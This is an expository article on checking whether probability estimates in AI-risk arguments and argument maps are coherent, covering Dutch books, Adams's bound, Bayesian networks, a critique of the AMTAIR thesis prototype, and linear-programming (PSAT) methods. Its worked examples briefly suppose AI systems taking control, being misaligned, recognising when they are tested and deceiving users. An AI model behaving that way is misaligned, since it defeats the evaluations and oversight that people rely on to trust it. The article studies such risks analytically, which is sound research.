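# Automated Probabilistic Coherence Checks on Argument Maps and AI Risk Estimates

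## Credences, argument maps and the rules of probability

A probabilistic coherence check tests whether the probabilities that a person or a model has given to several statements could all belong to one probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the claim that a global treaty will limit AI development before 2040 and, when asked again in different words, gives 55% to the claim that no such treaty will exist by then. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%, but hers add up to 115%. At least one of her numbers has to change, which we can tell without waiting until 2040 or knowing anything about treaties, but the sum doesn't show which one.

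People rarely make this mistake in so simple a case. It is much easier to make in an argument with a dozen statements, and writers on AI risk often attach numbers to arguments like that. Many of these arguments end in an estimate of P(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existentially catastrophic outcome. There is no standard method for estimating it. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate for extinction below 0.01% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's above 99.99%.

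### Numbers on an argument map

A *credence* is the probability that a person or model assigns to a statement A, written P(A). A *conditional credence*, written P(B|A), is the probability assigned to B assuming A is true. P(B|A) can differ a lot from P(B). For example, someone may think an AI takeover is unlikely overall because she doubts that powerful enough systems will ever exist, but still think it is likely if they do.

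An *argument map* is a diagram of statements, with links showing which statements support, entail or count against others. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Argument mapping* starts with an example that has one premise, that death is inevitable, and one conclusion, that life is meaningless. Drawing an arrow from the premise to the conclusion does not make the inference a good one. The map below has three premises. Its structure follows a model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), but its numbers are invented.

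| Label | Statement | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Developers build transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | P(T) | 0.80 |
| K | AI systems take control of the world from humans | P(K given T) | 0.30 |
| M | The systems in control are misaligned: their goals conflict with human interests | P(M given T and K) | 0.50 |
| D | Conclusion: humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power over its future | P(D) | to be worked out |

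A single arrow runs from T, K and M together to D because, in this model, all three are needed to establish the conclusion. Each credence after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a well-known six-premise argument in the same way. The steps still need arguments as well as numbers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe catastrophe as a chain from a hazardous process through failed intervention to failed recovery, and they insist that every arrow needs its own empirical or theoretical argument.

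### The axioms and the product rule

For a finite set of statements, probability has three axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them in roughly this form:

1. No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. A logical truth has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Most of the useful rules follow from these. A and its denial cannot both be true, and "A or not A" is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The treaty forecaster broke this rule. If A entails B, then P(A) can be no larger than P(B), because B is true in every case where A is true, and any other cases where B is true cannot have negative probability.

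Conditional credences come in through the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Applied twice to the map, it gives P(T and K and M) = 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.12. This does not assume that the premises are independent. The 0.50 already reflects any connection between takeover and misalignment, provided the person supposed T and K when she chose that number. If she estimated M on its own, the product is generally not the probability that all three are true.

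Since T, K and M together entail D in this model, P(D) must be at least 0.12. It can be higher because *The Economics of p(doom)* includes another route to disaster, in which the AI that takes over is well aligned but not corrigible (humans cannot correct it). If an aligned AI that takes over has a 10% chance of not being corrigible, this route adds 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.012 and raises P(D) to 0.132. The safe outcomes are no transformative AI (0.20), transformative AI without a takeover (0.56), and a takeover by aligned and corrigible systems (0.108). Together with P(D), they add up to 1, as they should.

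Someone who fills in only a chain like this one cannot be incoherent, because any values between 0 and 1 will fit some distribution. Incoherence becomes possible when she gives more numbers than are needed to determine the distribution. Herrington and his co-authors built a website on which users set probabilities at each branch of a tree of AI threats and the site calculates the total. Users can also pin a number higher up the tree. The branches below it then stop affecting the result, so the pinned number can be inconsistent with the numbers beneath it.

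The product rule can also reveal errors in published arithmetic. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that four safeguards fail, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed: scientific barriers to powerful AI, a ban on building it, alignment, and human oversight. They describe a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working, and their preprint gives the resulting risk as roughly 24% to 81%. But multiplying failure chances of 75% to 95% gives a risk of 32% to 81%. Each safeguard would need a 30% chance of working for the risk to be 24%. The error doesn't affect their argument, and finding it takes no knowledge of AI.

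### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

An older argument against incoherent credences treats them as betting prices. Someone with a credence of 0.60 in a statement regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and will buy or sell at that price. The treaty forecaster will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket on the treaty and 55 cents for a ticket against it. She spends $1.15 in total, but exactly one ticket will pay $1, so she loses 15 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that are each fair by someone's credences but together guarantee them a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If her credences added up to less than 100%, an opponent could guarantee her a loss by buying both tickets from her instead.

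Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that this example generalizes. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem for a finite list of events: the stated probabilities avoid a Dutch book if and only if they extend to a probability distribution over all combinations of those events. Credences that extend in this way are called *coherent*.

Without a guarantee that coherent credences are safe, everybody might be open to a sure loss, and obeying the axioms would then protect nobody, as Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments*. The proof of that guarantee is short. If some probability distribution fits the credences, then under that distribution every bet priced at those credences has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of such bets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists. Proving the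 converse, that incoherent credences always allow a set of bets with a sure loss, takes more work. In practice, a linear program (a standard optimisation method) finds the bets. Andrews notes that because the theorem holds in both directions, no further test of the same answers could show that a model is incoherent once it has passed the full test.

De Finetti dealt with conditional credences by means of a bet that is off, with the price refunded, if the condition turns out false. This makes it possible to write a Dutch book against the map. Suppose its author keeps P(T) = 0.80 and P(K|T) = 0.30, but when somebody asks her directly about "T and K" she says 0.40. The product rule allows only 0.24. An opponent sells her a $1 ticket on "T and K" for 40 cents. He buys from her, for 30 cents, a $1 ticket on K that is off unless T is true. He also buys from her a ticket that pays 30 cents if T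 is true, for which her fair price is 0.80 × 30 = 24 cents. Her gains and losses in dollars are:

| What happens | Ticket on "T and K" | Ticket on K, off unless T | Ticket on T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and K | +0.60 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| T but not K | −0.40 | +0.30 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| Not T | −0.40 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.16 |

The loss is always 16 cents, which is exactly the gap between 0.40 and 0.24.

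### Nobody has to take the bets

An obvious objection is that she may never meet an opponent clever enough to find the right tickets, and she can walk away if she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that an opponent who took the opposite side of each bet would hand her a sure gain, so the possibility of a sure loss seems a poor reason to change her mind. In some cases, the price a person would pay for a bet also doesn't match her credence. Hájek's example is a person who needs a dollar for the bus home and will gamble at bad odds to get it. AI risk is a more extreme case, because nobody would be around to collect on a ticket that pays out on human extinction. A sensible person would pay almost nothing for that ticket, however high her credence in extinction.

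The usual reply goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926. On this reading, the lost money only illustrates a conflict that already existed. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The treaty forecaster values a ticket against the treaty at 55 cents when she is asked about the chance of no treaty, but her 60% for the treaty itself suggests a value of 40 cents for the same ticket. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", and refusing to bet does not remove it.

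The reply has limits. Going from 60% for the treaty to 40 cents against it assumes that her credence in a denial is 1 minus her credence in the claim, which is part of what the argument was supposed to establish. The philosopher Brian Hedden has made this objection. Also, a person who is less than certain of a mathematical theorem because she has not heard of a proof may be incoherent without having given the same thing two different values, and it would be odd to call her unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes only that, given idealising assumptions about how credences guide the evaluation of options, incoherence is a defect in that evaluation.

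For argument maps, an even weaker justification for coherence is probably enough. The author attached numbers to her premises so that readers could combine them, and incoherent numbers give different results depending on where the reader starts. A reader of the map above gets 0.40 or 0.24 for the same pair of premises, which is a fault in the map whether or not anybody bets.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

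Coherence concerns how credences fit with each other, while calibration and accuracy concern how they compare with outcomes. Credences are *calibrated* if statements come true as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of all the statements given 70% should turn out true. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for a statement that came true and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

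A forecaster can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and every morning she announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day. Her forecasts are coherent because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but her Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 of a rival who says 50% every morning.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a more extreme case of coherent but inaccurate credences, in which a forecaster is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Her resulting credences are all 0 or 1, and they match the probability distribution that gives that absurd outcome probability 1, so no Dutch book exists against her. But she can expect the worst possible Brier score, 1, on the question of whether prices will rise by exactly 150%.

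It happens in the other direction too. Someone who gives 0.95 to a true statement and 0.10 to its denial is incoherent, with a Brier score of about 0.006, while the coherent answer of 0.50 to both scores 0.25. (A coherent pair close to hers, 0.925 and 0.075, would have scored slightly better whichever statement was true.)

A coherence check doesn't settle the big disagreements about AI risk, because very different estimates can all pass it. For example, with the four safeguards of Cappelen and colleagues, an optimist who gives each a 90% chance of working gets a risk of one in ten thousand. Someone who gives each 50% gets 6.25%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%.

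### Testing without outcomes

Coherence is still worth checking for AI risk estimates because calibration and Brier scores are mostly unavailable for them. Measuring calibration requires many settled questions, and a Brier score requires at least one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that estimates of existential risk from AI rely heavily on theoretical argument, expert judgement and reasoning about scenarios that have never occurred, whereas other kinds of risk assessment can draw on historical data. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his horizon partly because many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified, but that is still a wait of nearly fifty years for one outcome, and if the outcome is a catastrophe, it will come too late for anyone to learn from it.

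Policymakers will have to make decisions before those outcomes are known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting on limited evidence may lead to ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. Researchers can run a coherence check as soon as someone writes down the probabilities. The check cannot replace outcomes as a test of accuracy because, as Andrews notes, a coherent model may still have terrible beliefs.

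Besides the credences, the check needs a correct account of the logical relations among the statements. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about ranges of stock returns, so they could use arithmetic to determine which ranges overlap or add up to others. When an argument map is written in ordinary prose, somebody has to work out the relations from the links, and a link that means "supports" constrains the credences much less than one that means "entails".

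## What each link in an argument map requires of the numbers

A link in an argument map can mean that one or more statements guarantee another, make it more likely, or count against it. Each kind of link needs its own test, and some links don't limit the credences until the author supplies more numbers.

### Valid steps and Adams's bound

A deductive step is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where all its premises are true. Someone who is certain of the premises should then be certain of the conclusion, but hardly anyone is certain of premises about the future of AI. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) asks what a person should think of an argument's conclusion if she sees that the argument is valid and believes its premises but isn't sure of them. Adams and Levine study the same problem, and remark that people who draw inferences usually want some assurance that their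 conclusions are probable, as well as that they follow. Logicians also call the subject "uncertainty propagation", a term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability*.

The answer is a bound that goes back to the American philosopher Ernest Adams. The *uncertainty* of a statement is the probability that it is false, so a statement with a credence of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. With premises X, Y and Z and conclusion C:

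1 − P(C) ≤ [1 − P(X)] + [1 − P(Y)] + [1 − P(Z)]

Because the argument is valid, C can be false only when at least one premise is false, so the probability that C is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum on the right, because the sum includes every case in which some premise is false and counts a case more than once if several premises are false in it.

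Suppose premises X, Y and Z have credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their uncertainties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so the conclusion must have a credence of at least 0.4. A person who gives the conclusion 0.3 is incoherent. The bound can't be tighter, because a credence of exactly 0.4 is possible. Perhaps no two premises are ever false together, so X alone is false in 10% of cases, Y alone in 20% and Z alone in 30%. All three are then true in the remaining 40%, and the conclusion might be true only in those cases.

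The bound sets a minimum for the conclusion but no maximum, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. To set a maximum, the map must also include the claim that the conclusion is true only if all the premises are. The conclusion's credence then can't exceed that of the least probable premise, so in the example it must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. In some links, the premises together rule a statement out, and the bound applies to the statement's denial. If two premises at 0.9 and 0.8 together rule out C, "not C" must have a credence of at least 0.7, so C can have at most 0.3.

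Adams's bound holds for every coherent set of credences only if the step is valid. If a step is invalid, its premises can all be true while its conclusion is false. Someone who is certain that this is so can coherently give every premise probability 1 and the conclusion probability 0, which violates the bound. A checker that applies the bound to invalid steps will therefore flag some coherent credences as incoherent.

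### Premises that depend on one another

A credence of 0.45 in the conclusion is coherent, although many readers would object that the three credences in the example multiply to 0.504. Multiplying unconditional credences assumes that the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the probability of the others. An argument map usually contains nothing to justify that assumption.

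Here is a distribution that gives 0.45:

| Which premises are false | Probability |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.05 |
| X only | 0.05 |
| Y only | 0.15 |
| Z only | 0.30 |
| None (the conclusion is true only here) | 0.45 |

X is false in 10% of cases, Y in 20% and Z in 30%, as the credences require. The chance that all three are true is lower than the product because Z is never false together with either of the others. Something similar could happen in an argument about AI risk. Suppose one premise is that AI capabilities will advance very quickly and another is that governments will leave AI mostly unregulated. Fast progress might alarm governments into acting, and each premise would then make the other less likely. Premises can also make each other more likely, as "alignment is hard" and "developers deploy misaligned systems" probably do, and then the product is too low.

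The objection to 0.45 would be right if the three numbers were conditional credences, like those on the map of T, K and M in the previous section. If 0.8 is the credence in Y given X, and 0.7 is the credence in Z given both, the product rule makes the probability that all three are true exactly 0.504. The conclusion must be at least that probable, so 0.45 is incoherent. Whether the four numbers are coherent therefore depends on what the author was supposing when she chose them, and a checker can't determine which test to apply unless the map records this. A checker that treats the numbers as unconditional will miss some real faults, and more of them as arguments get longer. For example, ten premises at 0.9 each have a total uncertainty of 1, so Adams's bound allows the conclusion any probability.

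### Evidence for and against

Most arrows on a map of an AI risk argument represent something weaker than a valid step. Let E be the statement that the next generation of AI models passes its developers' alignment tests, and C the statement that those models are aligned. E supports C but does not guarantee it. If the author assigns E a probability of 0.6, the probability axioms allow any credence in C from 0 to 1. Even 0.99 for E and 0.01 for C would be coherent, since she might think the tests are easy to pass and aligned models are very rare.

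The link begins to constrain her numbers when she adds a conditional credence. C can be true together with E or without it, so

P(C) = P(E) × P(C|E) + P(not E) × P(C|not E)

This is the *law of total probability*, and it follows from the third axiom and the product rule. Suppose she gives 0.6 to E and 0.6 to C given E. The first term is then 0.36. The second is P(C|not E) times 0.4, which can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Her credence in C must therefore lie between 0.36 and 0.76, so it cannot be 0.3. If she also gives 0.2 to C given not E (the models fail their tests), P(C) must be 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44.

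With three of these numbers, we can also check whether E supports C or counts against it. Suppose she gives 0.7 to C instead. That is within the permitted range, but it makes P(C|not E) equal to (0.70 − 0.36)/0.4 = 0.85. The models would then be more likely to be aligned if they fail the tests than if they pass. This breaks no axiom of probability, so a coherence check will pass it. But the numbers conflict with the word "supports", and this is worth reporting separately because one of the two must be wrong.

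Counter-evidence works the same way. Let F be the statement that someone catches one of the models deceiving its users. Marking F as an objection to C doesn't by itself restrict any credence. But if the author gives 0.5 to F and 0.2 to C given F, the cases where F is true contribute 0.10 to her credence in C and the others contribute at most 0.5, so that credence can be at most 0.60. With the supporting link as well, it must be between 0.36 and 0.60.

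Some objections are aimed at an inference and leave its conclusion alone. A critic might say that the models can tell when they are being tested, so that passing the tests proves little. Call this statement U. It would be a mistake to treat it as evidence against C, because models that recognise tests could perfectly well be aligned. What it threatens is the credence in C given E, and the test has to be run inside the cases where E is true:

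P(C|E) = P(U|E) × P(C|E and U) + P(not U|E) × P(C|E and not U)

If the author gives 0.5 to U given E, and 0.1 to C given both U and E, the right-hand side is at most 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, so her original 0.6 for C given E is too high. A checker that treated U as ordinary counter-evidence would have looked for P(C|U), found no value, and passed the map.

### Why a completed tree cannot fail

As with the chain of T, K and M, the estimates in the alignment-test example cannot be incoherent unless the author gives more numbers than the map needs. Her estimates of 0.6 for E, 0.6 for C given E and 0.2 for C given not E fix the probability of every combination of the two statements: 0.36 for both, 0.24 for E alone, 0.08 for C alone and 0.32 for neither. These add up to 1, as they would for any three estimates between 0 and 1. Only a fourth number, such as a separate estimate of C, could conflict with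 the first three.

The same is true of much larger diagrams. A *Bayesian network* is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its immediate causes, or parents. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* (Meyer, 2025) gives the probability of any complete combination of values as the product of one entry from each table. Since no entry is negative, no product is either. The products also add up to 1. To show this, we start with a variable that has no arrows leading out of it. Its probabilities add up to 1 for each combination of its parents, so summing over it removes it from the calculation, and repeating this step removes every other variable in turn. A probability tree is a simple case of the same thing. Anyone who fills in a tree or network with exactly the numbers it needs will therefore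 be coherent, even if she chooses those numbers carelessly.

Herrington and his co-authors built their website this way at AI Safety Camp in 2026. The questions in its basic tree are whether AI makes the danger worse, whether most of that danger comes from a single AI or from several, whether the single AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and whether it expects the danger to occur. In one of the team's examples, a user raises the chance of catastrophe in worlds with several dangerous AIs from 10% to 15%, and her total rises by 2.2 percentage points. This implies that she gives those worlds a probability of 44%, since 5 × 0.44 = 2.2.

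The site never asks for a separate estimate of the total. This is convenient for a user who wants a usable number, but it removes a chance to discover a mistake. If she believed the risk was about 5% and her branches add up to 20%, she can discover the inconsistency only if she wrote down the 5% first. Pinning a number higher up the tree gives her a second estimate to compare. The site lets her switch between the pinned value and the value that the lower branches imply, but its guide describes no warning when they disagree. A consistency check would only need to subtract one from the other.

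### AMTAIR and its redundant numbers

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, describes a very different design. Its prototype, AMTAIR, uses language models to turn texts about AI risk into Bayesian networks. A model first reads a paper and writes its structure in Argdown, a plain-text notation in which indented lines stand for the reasons bearing on the line above. The program then generates questions about probabilities, and a model answers them from the text, estimating whatever the author left out. The answers go into BayesDown, an extension of Argdown. For Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, AMTAIR produced a network of 23 statements and 29 arrows, and more than 100 questions.

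AMTAIR asks for more numbers than a network needs. For a statement with parents, it requests a credence for every combination of the parents and also an unconditional credence, which the tables already determine. The chapter *AMTAIR* includes this sample entry:

| Credence | Value |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 0.10 |
| Existential risk, given power-seeking AI | 0.65 |
| Existential risk, given no power-seeking AI | 0.001 |

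If x is the credence in power-seeking, the law of total probability gives 0.10 = 0.65x + 0.001(1 − x), so x = 0.099/0.649, or about 0.153. The entry is coherent on its own because 0.10 lies between 0.001 and 0.65, but it would be inconsistent with any other credence in power-seeking elsewhere on the map. If that credence were 0.30, existential risk would have to be about 0.196, nearly twice the stated figure.

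Several of Meyer's published examples give the extra number, but their credences are inconsistent. In an excerpt from the Carlsmith network, existential catastrophe has a credence of 0.05, human disempowerment has 0.208, and catastrophe has 0.95 given disempowerment and zero otherwise. The last three numbers imply a credence in catastrophe of 0.95 × 0.208, or about 0.198, roughly four times the stated 0.05. A similar sample in the thesis's theory chapter also gives 0.05 where its other numbers imply 0.191. The 0.208 may come from a multiplication that stopped too early, since it is the product of three (0.80, 0.40 and 0.65) of the six premise credences that Meyer attributes to Carlsmith. The contradiction arose in the extracted network, so it doesn't show that Carlsmith's own numbers conflict.

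The other failure is in Meyer's simplest test case, a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Rain has a probability of 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. The sprinkler's overall probability should therefore be 0.002 + 0.320 = 0.322, but Meyer's table has 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass. The two values were evidently swapped. Once they are swapped back, the value for wet grass is still slightly wrong, at 0.448 instead of the 0.453 that the tables imply. The figure of 0.448 would be right if the grass were never wet without rain or a sprinkler, but the table gives wet grass a 1% chance in that case. Meyer correctly writes that all the distributions sum to 1.0 and that the values form a plausible story, but checking that each statement and its denial add up to 1 can't detect this kind of error.

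### Which checks AMTAIR performs

Meyer's description of the pipeline includes a stage that validates that the graph has no loops and "checks probability consistency". The printed code doesn't show this consistency check. Its parser reads the statements, their positions and their numbers into a table, but never compares the numbers with each other. If the numbers in an entry have a formatting error, the parser leaves the fields blank and continues, which removes the numbers a check would need. The drawing function labels and colours each statement by its stated unconditional credence, so a viewer would see 0.05 on catastrophe and 0.21 on disempowerment with no indication of a problem.

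Elsewhere Meyer describes the checking as future work. The passage on keeping probabilities coherent says that the notation allows a "future system" to detect and resolve inconsistencies. *Discussion* (Meyer, 2025) lists "automated consistency checking" as future research. It also says it would be essential to feed the system contradictory texts and see whether it flags them or quietly reconciles them, a test not yet done. *Conclusion* (Meyer, 2025) says the validation of the whole system "remains preliminary".

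Meyer reports in an appendix to the thesis that language models frequently violated the constraints of probability when they extracted numbers piecemeal. To fix this, Meyer used a separate prompt for probabilities that emphasised consistency. The version printed in the main text includes instructions to estimate unconditional and conditional credences and to keep the structure of the map, but no instruction to make the numbers agree. Such an instruction might help, but the program could also do the arithmetic itself in a few lines of code, which seems more reliable.

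### Misread links

All of these tests depend on reading the links correctly, and the links in AMTAIR are easy to misread. In ordinary Argdown, a plus sign marks a reason for a statement and a minus sign marks a reason against it. Meyer adapted the notation so that an indented line is a cause of the line above. The parser uses the plus or minus sign only to measure how far a line is indented, then discards it. In the notebook that accompanies the thesis, the Carlsmith map has minus signs throughout, so anyone who read it as standard Argdown would take human disempowerment to be an argument against existential catastrophe.

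The notebook's parser also missed a link. It finds a statement's place in the hierarchy by counting the spaces before its sign, and the line for human disempowerment has none. The parser therefore treated disempowerment as a separate starting point, unconnected to catastrophe, and the program generated no question about the probability of catastrophe given disempowerment. A model answering that list of questions could give 0.05 to catastrophe and 0.208 to disempowerment without failing any check, because it would not have been asked for the conditional credence that exposed the conflict.

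A misreading can also cause a false alarm. Except in the last row, the table below uses numbers from this section and from the earlier map of T, K, M and D.

| What the author meant | How the checker read it | Credences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E supports C | E entails C | E 0.60, C 0.44 | False alarm: the checker wants at least 0.60 for C |
| X, Y and Z together entail C | They merely support C | X 0.9, Y 0.8, Z 0.7, C 0.3 | Hidden fault: C should be at least 0.4 |
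| T, K and M together entail D | Each entails D by itself | T 0.80, D 0.132 | False alarm: the checker wants at least 0.80 for D |
| K has 0.30 on the supposition that T is true | "Either T is false or K is true" has 0.30 | T 0.80, "T and K" 0.24 | False alarm: the checker wants 0.10 for "T and K" |
| Catastrophe by 2040, and catastrophe by 2100 | One statement with two credences | 0.05 and 0.20 | False alarm: the two should differ |

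The fourth row concerns a premise that is very common in arguments about AI, "if developers build transformative AI, it will take control". People who put a number on a sentence like this normally mean the probability of K supposing T. With 0.80 for T and 0.30 for the premise, T and K together then have a probability of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. In elementary logic, however, "if T then K" is false only when T is true and K is false. On that reading, a credence of 0.30 in the premise leaves 0.70 for T without K, and since T has 0.80, only 0.10 remains for T and K together. A checker that translates the sentence into elementary logic will therefore reject the correct answer of 0.24.

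Filling gaps can cause false alarms too. Meyer describes an algorithm that supplies missing probabilities by assuming as much disorder as possible. If a cruder program entered 0.5 for the missing credence in C given not E, the probability of C in the alignment-test example would be 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56. An author who had said 0.44 would look incoherent, even though her estimate conflicted only with the 0.5 that the program had filled in.

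Better language models should make fewer of these mistakes, but some of the difficulty comes from the texts. Meyer observes in *Discussion* that when the system can't tell whether one claim supports another or is merely related to it, the author has often left this unclear. Human readers also disagree. Two people independently mapped a paper on near-term AI as a risk factor for Meyer. They agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal links, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. Some of their conditional credences, such as the chance of nuclear conflict given compromised political decision-making, differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

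Two readers are too few to show how common such gaps are, but a gap of that size can change the result of a check. Suppose an author gives E a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.3, and describes in words how strongly E supports C. If a reader takes those words to mean a probability of 0.6 for C given E, the author's numbers are incoherent, because C would have to be at least 0.36. If another reader takes them to mean 0.3, the minimum for C is 0.18 and the numbers pass. A program that extracts numbers from prose should therefore test every reasonable reading and, if the map fails on only some of them, ask the author which she meant.

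## Computing whether any probability distribution fits, and how badly it fails

An argument map can pass a separate test at every link and still be incoherent, because links share statements and each test covers only a few numbers. A computer can check whether one probability distribution fits the whole map by solving a linear program, which means searching for quantities that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

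### Atoms and weights

The program starts by listing the *atoms*, which are the possible combinations of true and false across all the statements. For example, the two statements T (developers build transformative AI) and K (AI systems take control) have four atoms. Each atom has an unknown probability. These probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the credence in a statement must equal the total probability of the atoms in which it is true.

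Conditional credences need a small rearrangement, because P(Q|P) is a ratio of two unknowns and the program can only handle sums. If someone gives Q a credence of r supposing P, multiplying both sides by P(P) turns her credence into a linear equation:

P(P and Q) − r × P(P) = 0

An atom in which P and Q are both true adds (1 − r) times its weight to the left-hand side, and an atom in which P is true and Q is false subtracts r times its weight. The table shows this for the author in the first section who gave 0.80 to T, 0.30 to K given T and, when asked directly, 0.40 to "T and K".

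| Atom | Weight | T | "T and K" | K given T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and K | w1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| T but not K | w2 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| K but not T | w3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | w4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Required total | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

For "T and K" to have probability 0.40 and T to have probability 0.80, w1 and w2 must both be 0.40. The equation for K given T then comes to 0.70 × 0.40 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.16 instead of 0, so no weights fit. Her guaranteed loss in the Dutch book was also 16 cents. If she had given "T and K" 0.24, the weights 0.24 and 0.56 would have worked, with the remaining 0.20 split in any way between the last two atoms. There are often many solutions, but the program has to find only one.

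An entailment removes atoms from the list. If T, K and M together entail D, the program leaves out the atom in which the three premises are true and D is false. A credence stated as a range, such as "between 10% and 30%", becomes a pair of inequalities. The program can also find the lowest and highest credences in a statement that are consistent with the other numbers. For the valid argument with premises at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it returns a minimum of 0.4 for the conclusion, the same as Adams's bound. It also works on maps for which nobody has a formula.

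### When the condition has probability zero

When P(P) is 0, the equation for a conditional credence becomes 0 − r × 0 = 0, which is true for every r. Someone who is certain that nobody will build transformative AI could therefore give 0.9 to K given T and 0.9 to "not K" given T, and the program would pass her credences.

The same thing can happen when she has not stated a credence in T. Her two conditional credences require the atoms with T to have a total weight of 1.8 × P(T), which is possible only if P(T) is 0. The program can set P(T) to 0, so it reports that her numbers are coherent. A bettor could still exploit them by selling her both conditional tickets for 90 cents each. She would then lose 80 cents if T is true. If T is false, both bets are called off and she loses nothing, so this is not a sure loss.

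A careful checker therefore uses the program to find the largest P(T) consistent with the other numbers. If the answer is 0, it runs the test again using only the atoms in which T is true, with weights that sum to 1. If several conditions can only have probability 0, it keeps the atoms in which at least one of them is true and repeats the test if necessary. This matters for AI risk because people often give credences conditional on suppositions they consider almost impossible.

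### From Boole to column generation

In *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, Finger (2019) traces the problem back to George Boole, who asked in 1854 how to get from the probabilities of some events to the probability of another event connected with them. Several people later rediscovered the problem independently. In the 1960s Theodore Hailperin showed that linear programming answers Boole's question, and he later extended the method to conditional probabilities. In 1986 Nils Nilsson introduced the problem to AI researchers as part of what he called probabilistic logic, writing it as a matrix of ones and zeros with a row for each statement and a column for each atom. Computer scientists now call the problem *probabilistic satisfiability*, or PSAT.

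The difficulty is the number of columns, since n statements can produce up to 2^n atoms. The 23 statements in AMTAIR's network for Carlsmith's argument could produce 8,388,608, and a map with 40 statements could produce over a trillion. Logical relations between the statements often greatly reduce the number. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about 14 events concerning a stock's next-day return, but each event was a combination of the same four ranges, so there were four atoms instead of 16,384. Andrews notes that the computation needed to solve the program is polynomial in the number of atoms and events, which helps only if there aren't too many atoms.

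PSAT is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed solution is quick to verify but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), which translates a problem in game theory into PSAT, gives a short argument for this. If k credences are coherent, some distribution that fits them gives positive weight to at most k + 1 atoms, so that distribution is quick to check. If every credence is 1, the problem is whether all the statements can be true together, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. According to Finger, conditional credences make PSAT no harder in this sense unless a single constraint combines credences with different conditions, for example "K is twice as likely given T as given not T". The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

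The usual remedy is *column generation*, which avoids writing out the full list of atoms. It is easiest to understand in terms of bets:

1. The program starts with a few atoms and looks for weights on them that reproduce the credences.
2. If it finds none, the solver also returns a set of bets that would make a profit, at the stated credences, in every atom listed so far.
3. A second program, a SAT solver, searches the unlisted atoms for one in which those bets would not make a profit.
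4. If it finds one, that atom joins the list and the process starts again. If there isn't one, the bets are a Dutch book and the credences are incoherent.

Finger proves that a version of this procedure always ends with the right answer, but the number of rounds could in principle grow exponentially with the number of credences. The procedure is unnecessary for a map with ten statements, which has at most 1,024 atoms.

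### Why checking pairs is not enough

Running many small consistency checks is not a full substitute for solving the full program. Any failed check proves that the credences are incoherent, but credences can still be incoherent after passing all of them.

At most one of these three claims can be true: the first developer of transformative AI will be American, it will be Chinese, or it will be European. A forecaster who assesses them on different days gives each a probability of 0.5. Every pairwise test passes, because any two of her credences add up to 1, which is allowed. But all three add up to 1.5, so no probability distribution fits them.

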